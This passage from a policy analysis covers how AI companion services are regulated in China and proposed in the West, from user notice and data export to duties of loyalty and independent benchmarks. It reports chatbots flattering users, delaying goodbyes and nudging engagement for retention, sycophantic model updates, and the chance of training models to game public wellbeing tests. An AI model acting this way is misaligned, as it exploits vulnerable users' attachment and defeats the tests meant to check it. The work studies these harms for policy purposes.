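The Measures did not require Doubao or Qwen to remove companions for adults. Zhang Linghan, a law professor at China University of Political Science and Law, thinks the companies closed all user-made characters because they could not check each one for features that might turn a tool into a companion. 南都N视频's *拟人化互动服务之变* (2026) quotes Zhang and the commentator Tian Feng, who says Shanghai's regulator had already removed 14,000 characters for violations.

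Cost probably mattered too. Li Di, who runs the AI company Nextie, told 中国新闻周刊 that computing for most companion products costs about ten times their expected revenue. Doubao had around 345 million monthly users in March 2026 and Qwen 166 million, so their companies could easily give up a side feature that earned little and brought legal risk. Tencent had already removed similar characters from its Yuanbao assistant on 30 June.

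Many users then looked for other apps to host their companions. Beijing Daily found them discussing how to transfer a character's personality to apps such as Maoxiang and Xingye, while rival companies advertised to them. Some of these apps are better at making money from attachment. After ten exchanges with a new character on Xingye, a reporter saw a message about a secret file that might concern the user. Opening the file cost about 4 yuan. Article 19 does not cover this tactic because the user is not trying to leave, though officials might treat it as manipulation under Article 8. The reporter also found that AI labels were in grey text that was hard to see against the background, and that a number for reporting harmful content was out of service.

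Several companion apps have tightened access. MoMood asks adults for their name, identity number and an emergency contact. Xingye's mode for minors asks for a guardian's details and locks users out from 10 p.m. to 6 a.m. Children can still register with a parent's phone or identity card. Just Security found that Maoxiang's privacy policy of 15 July said only that the app "may" require age verification.

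Before July, a local CAC office in Hangzhou had the app EchoMe withdrawn for corrections after journalists reported sexual content and a youth mode that users could skip. On 20 July the CAC publicised a four-month campaign to protect minors online, whose targets include AI apps with harmful characters, according to 南都N视频's *AI伴侣乱象调查续* (2026). The outlet's journalists still found sexualised characters on another app that month, including one described as a 16-year-old girl. No authority appears to have announced a fine under the Measures.

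Users have little influence over how companies comply. 程 (2026), in *告别“赛博恋人”？*, describes a complaint from a self-described minor who had paid for a companion on another app, saying that the app restricted the character without notice and that customer service could not be found. The ban on virtual partners for minors may have justified the restriction, but not keeping the user's money.

### The case for the rules

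Chinese officials can order changes without waiting for a lawsuit, and the rules cover adults as well as children. Chen Liang, a law dean quoted in *人工智能拟人化互动服务管理新规施行* (郭, 2026), expects the rules to push companies away from maximising how often users return and towards healthier products.

Supporters also cite a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 pupils in seven provinces. Nearly half turned to AI when something troubled them, according to People's Daily Overseas Edition, in *给“AI陪伴”划定安全边界* (2026). About a fifth preferred chatting only with AI to talking with real people, according to Just Security. The survey does not show that AI caused this preference, but it gives regulators a reason to act early on products built for children.

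### Privacy, politics and loneliness

To recognise a suicidal or dependent user, an operator must analyse conversations that the user may never have shared with anyone else. Software can do most of this analysis, but contacting a relative reveals the crisis to someone the user may have been avoiding. Even a low rate of false alarms would affect many people, as with OpenAI's detector for emotional reliance, and under China's rules each false alarm would alert the user's family or friends.

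Zhang says companies have no measurable threshold for deciding when to intervene. Detecting dependence also requires a long record of the user's emotional life, because dependence builds up over many conversations. In an interview in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *Using Institutional Safeguards to Prevent the Risks of Artificial Intimacy* (2026), Xin Yanyan of Fudan University supports the rules but considers it an open question how far platforms may intervene.

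Better protection could require more monitoring. 董 and 汪 (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现*, criticise the Measures for using a single standard to identify vulnerable groups, and would also consider a person's mental state. A bereaved 30-year-old may well need more help than a contented 70-year-old, but the operator would have to know about the bereavement to provide it.

The Measures also serve political aims. Article 8 bans content that incites people to overthrow the socialist system or promotes "historical nihilism", a term for challenges to the Communist Party's account of history. A companion that sympathised with a user's political anger could break the same article as one that encouraged suicide. Article 11 requires training data to conform to socialist core values. Operators must keep network logs, and software that searches intimate conversations for signs of despair could also search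 them for signs of disloyalty, though the Measures do not tell operators to report dissent. Because the assessments are not public, outsiders cannot tell how officials balance political aims with protecting users.

Restrictions may also deprive lonely people of support. Cheng Lu, another user in 中国新闻周刊's account, turned to an AI companion when people around her dismissed her troubles as a fuss over nothing. She says its acceptance made her less sensitive about her real relationships. Her experience doesn't show how most users fare, but the companies behind Doubao and Qwen removed such characters without asking which users the characters had helped, and the Measures gave the companies no reason to ask.

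## Proposals that go beyond current law

Legislators and companies have rarely asked users who are attached to AI companions what protection they want. In November 2025, Eom and colleagues asked 20 adults who had used companions such as Replika, Nomi.AI and ChatGPT for four months to five years. These users generally opposed both banning companions and letting companies do whatever they want. Many accepted guardrails against suicide but objected to ones that made a companion's personality bland.

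Some of the harm they described came from the product. One person who used a Nomi.AI companion to work through emotions could not stop it from producing sexual content. Another had nightmares after a companion brought up sexual violence without warning. Safety measures also caused distress. After OpenAI rerouted a ChatGPT user's conversation, the user noticed a new tone and a blue badge, and "felt stigmatized just for having a feeling".

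Complaining did not help these users. The rerouted user filed a disability discrimination complaint against OpenAI and, more than a month later, had heard nothing. A Replika moderator sent another user a "wall of legalese" and suggested that the user had probably tried to bypass the app's restrictions. Eom and colleagues conclude that the party with less control bears more responsibility: the company chooses the model, the memory and the guardrails, while the user copes with the results.

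The interviews support that conclusion as evidence of what users complain about, but the researchers took users' accounts as given and did not ask the companies for theirs. Their sample of forum members also leaves out people who quit after serious harm and the relatives of people who died. Committed users probably value continuity more than either group would, so the study cannot show how much safety should be given up for it.

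### Notice, appeal and export

Eom and colleagues suggest giving users notice of major model changes, a way to appeal safety interventions, and the ability to take their data elsewhere, but do not specify the details. Fraser, Szczuka and Ciriello (2026), in *Regulating Artificial Intimacy*, likewise want companies to introduce restrictions gradually and with adequate notice.

A useful notice would tell each affected user what will change, when and why. The reason matters because users suspect companies' motives. One interviewee thought OpenAI had presented cost-cutting as concern for its users. A weak rule would let companies give an uninformative reason, such as the "product function adjustments" Doubao cited. The North Carolina General Assembly's *AI Chatbots-Licensing, Safety, & Privacy* (2026), a bill introduced in May, would require notice and renewed consent when a company materially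 changes its terms of service. But a company can replace a model without changing its terms.

A right to appeal would entitle a rerouted user to an explanation and a review by a person who could correct the filter. A suicidal user might persuade the reviewer to lift a guardrail, so the guardrail should stay on until the review is over. The cost looks manageable for a large company. If OpenAI rerouted 800,000 users in a week and 1% of them appealed, it would need about 33 full-time reviewers, at ten minutes per appeal. A more likely problem is that the company would let software reject nearly every appeal.

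An export right would let users take their chat history, saved memories and persona instructions to another service. Subscribers who stay only because their shared past is there could then leave more easily. But users could not take the model, so a companion rebuilt from the same memories might feel like a stranger. Some users would move to services with fewer guardrails, and anyone who obtained the exported file could read months of private conversations. Even so, export has the strongest case of the three proposals, because it costs little and need not delay a safety change.

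### Engagement targets and wellbeing measures

The public mostly learns about engagement targets from leaks. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *It's Time for Accountability* (2026), an article by an advocacy group, cites leaked documents about Meta training chatbots to message users first. The stated aim was to "improve re-engagement and user retention". The public learned from employees about OpenAI's target of increasing daily users by 5%.

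A law could require companies to publish their engagement targets and the user tests behind each major release, though no legislature appears to have passed one. The tests would be more informative, because a company can drop a formal target or rename it "satisfaction" but still needs tests to choose between versions of a chatbot. Published tests would have shown whether OpenAI released its sycophantic update partly because of daily return rates. Companies would object that the results are trade secrets. Filing them confidentially with a regulator would address that objection, but users would not see them.

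Companies could also publish measures of wellbeing alongside retention. Knox and colleagues offer their list of harms, which includes reduced autonomy and poorer human relationships, partly as a guide to what developers should monitor. But a survey of current users would be easy to misread. Suppose 1,000 users rate their wellbeing at 6 out of 10 on average, and then the 100 unhappiest, who average 2, leave. The average rises to 6.4 although nobody feels better. To measure how its product affects wellbeing, a company would have to follow up with people who quit and compare users it had randomly assigned to different versions.

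### Incident reports, audits and researcher access

Fraser and colleagues compare Australia's online safety code with the early laws in California and New York and with OpenAI's policies. They find the Australian code strongest on accountability. Operators must accept complaints, refer appropriate ones to the eSafety Commissioner and report on compliance every year. Penalties can reach A$49.9 million. The paper discloses that one of the three researchers has an honorary advisory role with the Commissioner. The researchers also concede that the code, which concentrates on sexual and self-harm content, has few rules on harmful relationships.

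The North Carolina General Assembly's bill would require quarterly incident reports and a yearly outside audit, but only for chatbots that deal substantially with health information. The state's Department of Justice would receive both and could inspect source code, but it would have to keep trade secrets confidential, so the public might see little. The bill's licensing part provides $50,000, all for publicity.

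A company can report only the incidents it knows about, and when a user dies, it may see only an inactive account. Fraser and colleagues therefore suggest changing coroners' practice so that investigations record any connection with a chatbot. This would identify some deaths that crisis filters missed, though recording a connection would not establish cause.

California's legislators dropped independent audits from SB 243, but other proposals have revived the idea. The *SAFE KIDS Act* (2026), a U.S. Senate bill, would require them for certain AI systems. Future of Life Institute's *Safe AI for Kids Act* (2026), a model bill for states, would require a chatbot to pass a state-supervised evaluation before release. The evaluation would cover harms to minors, including emotional dependency. An auditor paid by the company may be lenient to keep the contract, and state supervision could help prevent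 this.

With access to companies' data, outside researchers could study relationships that last longer than any pre-release test and ask questions that an auditor with a fixed checklist would not. Fraser and colleagues say that researchers, like users and regulators, can see little of how companies identify risks or apply their policies.

### A duty of care

A duty of care requires a company to take reasonable steps to prevent harm it could foresee. Negligence law already allows injured people to sue on this basis, as Megan Garcia did. A statute could establish that the duty applies to chatbots and make companies act on it before anyone is hurt.

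Americans for Responsible Innovation wants Congress to impose such a duty on companies that develop or deploy chatbots used by minors. The companies would have to evaluate the risks to minors and publish the results, and families could rely on the duty in court. The group's main example is ChatGPT for Teens, which Common Sense Media found did not reliably direct teenagers in crisis to a hotline or professional. A required evaluation might well have caught this failure. But OpenAI already tests its models extensively, so the more important change would be a legal penalty for releasing a product despite a bad result.

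Nonnecke (2026) argues in *Why Congress Must Codify a Chatbot Duty of Care* that small companies could cope with such a duty, because courts judge what is reasonable in the circumstances and would probably expect less of a start-up than of OpenAI. That flexibility also makes it hard to predict what the duty requires, so companies will press for a list of steps that guarantees compliance. According to Fraser and colleagues, this is how Britain's planned duty of care for online platforms became a set of fairly specific rules that protect companies from liability if they follow them. The Future of Life Institute's bill is meant to prevent this by stating that compliance with industry standards does not prove a company took enough care.

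ITIF would rather give parents tools to limit time spent, rewards and sycophantic language, since a feature that harms one child may help another. Neither parental controls nor a duty limited to minors would protect adults. Fraser and colleagues propose an open-ended duty towards all users, which would include acting in their best interests. That requirement goes beyond an ordinary duty of care and comes close to a duty of loyalty.

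### A duty of loyalty

A duty of loyalty forbids a company from serving itself at the expense of people who trust it. Trustees and corporate directors already have such duties. In *A Duty of Loyalty for Privacy Law*, Richards and Hartzog (2022) propose extending the idea to companies that hold people's data and shape what they experience online. The duty would arise when the company invites a person's trust, the company controls that person's data and online experience, and the person exposes vulnerabilities in the belief that the company will not exploit them. AI companions fit all three conditions unusually well.

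The two duties can lead to different results.

| What the company does | Duty of care | Duty of loyalty |
|---|---|---|
| Trains a companion to delay goodbyes because this improves retention | A breach only if the company should have foreseen harm | Probably a breach, even if each delay is short |
| Offers a subscription when a user is most upset | Depends on how much harm was foreseeable | Probably a breach |
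| Releases a crisis filter after careless testing | Probably a breach | Probably not a breach, unless it cut corners for its own gain |
| Withdraws a dangerous model that users love | Probably no breach if it handles the change carefully | No breach if loyalty means serving users' best interests |

The last row depends on what loyalty means. Richards and Hartzog explain that a lawyer generally has to follow a client's wishes, while the trustee of a teenage orphan can refuse to buy the teenager a sports car and pay for education instead. They choose the trustee's standard for technology companies because most users know far less than the companies do. That standard could be paternalistic for an adult in love with a chatbot. A company might decide that ending the relationship was in the user's best interests when doing so would also save it money.

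*The Surprising Virtues of Data Loyalty* (Hartzog and Richards, 2021) acknowledges that critics call duties of loyalty vague and unworkable. *A Concrete Proposal for Data Loyalty* (Richards, Hartzog and Francis, 2023) responds with a model statute. It broadly bans conflicts with users' best interests and adds narrower rules on matters such as collecting data and influencing users. The North Carolina bill has a similar structure, but would also require operators of chatbots designed for companionship or emotional support to have "reasonably effective systems" to detect and prevent emotional dependence, and to put users' psychological wellbeing ahead of engagement and retention.

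That rule combines both duties. Its order of priorities reflects a duty of loyalty, while its "reasonably effective" wording reflects a duty of care. Richards and colleagues warn that some bills presented as imposing duties of loyalty actually impose duties of care. ITIF's *AI Companions Risk Over-Regulation with State Legislation* (2025) had already criticised an earlier North Carolina loyalty bill as too broad. A narrower rule could start with conduct that is easy to identify, such as selling upgrades to users in distress.

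### Independent tests of companion behaviour

Regulators would need evidence of chatbots' behavior from sources other than the chatbots' makers. In *INTIMA*, Kaffee, Pistilli and Jernite (2025) describe a public test they built at Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They drew 32 themes from Reddit posts by people attached to chatbots, then had language models write messages on these themes. The final test has 368 messages. In one, the user tells the chatbot that it is the only one who truly understands them. Another model judges whether each reply encourages companionship, for example by flattering the user or claiming to have emotions, or sets boundaries, for example by suggesting human support.

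All four models that Kaffee and colleagues tested in 2025 encouraged companionship more than they set boundaries. The gap was largest for Google's Gemma-3 and smallest for Microsoft's Phi-4. The researchers were most worried that boundaries weakened as users became more vulnerable, though this varied by model. When users disclosed loneliness or grief, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemma-3 set the fewest boundaries, while OpenAI's o3-mini and Phi-4 set more. The scores don't measure harm, and a follow-up question counted as an attempt to retain the user may simply be kind.

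More recent tests find similar weaknesses. *EIBench* (2026) reports that current models are good at support and rapport but struggle to maintain boundaries under pressure from a simulated user. In *CompanionBench* (2026), which separates a reply's warmth from its substance, models built for role-play rank near the bottom. *Beyond Small Talk* (Kwok, Ning and colleagues, 2026) applied INTIMA's measures to eight models, including GPT-5.6 Sol, and to human supporters' replies from an existing collection of support conversations. All eight models scored higher than the humans on sycophancy and on attempts to keep the conversation going.

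Kwok and colleagues also show why testing models on single messages can mislead. They gave four of the models messages of matching intimacy after different conversations. The earlier conversation significantly changed the model's behaviour in 119 of 832 comparisons, most often in whether it accepted or challenged the user's view of events. After a simulated user confided deeply and then returned to small talk, 30 of 38 initial differences were still detectable four messages later. In one case, GPT-5.6 Sol brought up a user's panic attacks when the user only wanted to find a school document, which a user might find attentive or intrusive.

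Even these conversations are very short compared with a relationship. Someone who sends 50 messages a day sends about 9,000 in six months, so a 20-message test covers roughly 0.2% of them. Dependence also develops in the user, and these tests replace the user with a simulation. *From Reliance to Overreliance* describes a participant who discussed a girl he liked with a chatbot called Psychologist over several conversations, then kept returning for guidance. Each of the chatbot's replies might pass INTIMA, so detecting that pattern requires following real people over time.

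### When the proposals conflict

A right to continuity could keep a harmful model in use. If the law had required six months' notice of every change, OpenAI would have had to leave its sycophantic update running until the autumn of 2025. The notice period should therefore depend on the reason for the change. A company could withdraw a dangerous model at once if it explained why and let users export their data, but would have to give several months' notice if it only wanted to save money. Companies would be tempted to describe cost cuts as safety measures, so a regulator would need to see the evidence of danger.

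Audits conflict with privacy because an auditor looking for missed cases has to read conversations that no filter flagged. If 1% of those users were dependent, estimating that rate to within 0.2 percentage points would take a random sample of about 9,500 people's histories. Removing names would not make the histories anonymous, since months of conversation can identify someone by their job, family and illnesses. Auditors could work on the company's servers and take away only totals. Asking users for consent would protect them better but might distort the sample, because people with the most to hide could refuse.

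North Carolina's bill would require operators to detect dependence, which means following one person across many conversations, but also to de-identify users' data before storing or analysing it. Replacing names with pseudonyms might satisfy both rules. Removing message times, another method the bill lists, would hide how often someone came back.

Any published score also gives companies a target to train for. INTIMA's test messages are public, so a developer could train a model to score well on them. If the model mentioned friends and counsellors in every reply, its boundary score would rise even if the rest of each reply still encouraged dependence. Auditors could keep some test conversations secret and replace them regularly, though companies would then find it harder to dispute a bad result. Kwok and colleagues warn of a more direct misuse, in which a company uses research on when chatbots'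 behaviour changes to make its own chatbot more manipulative.
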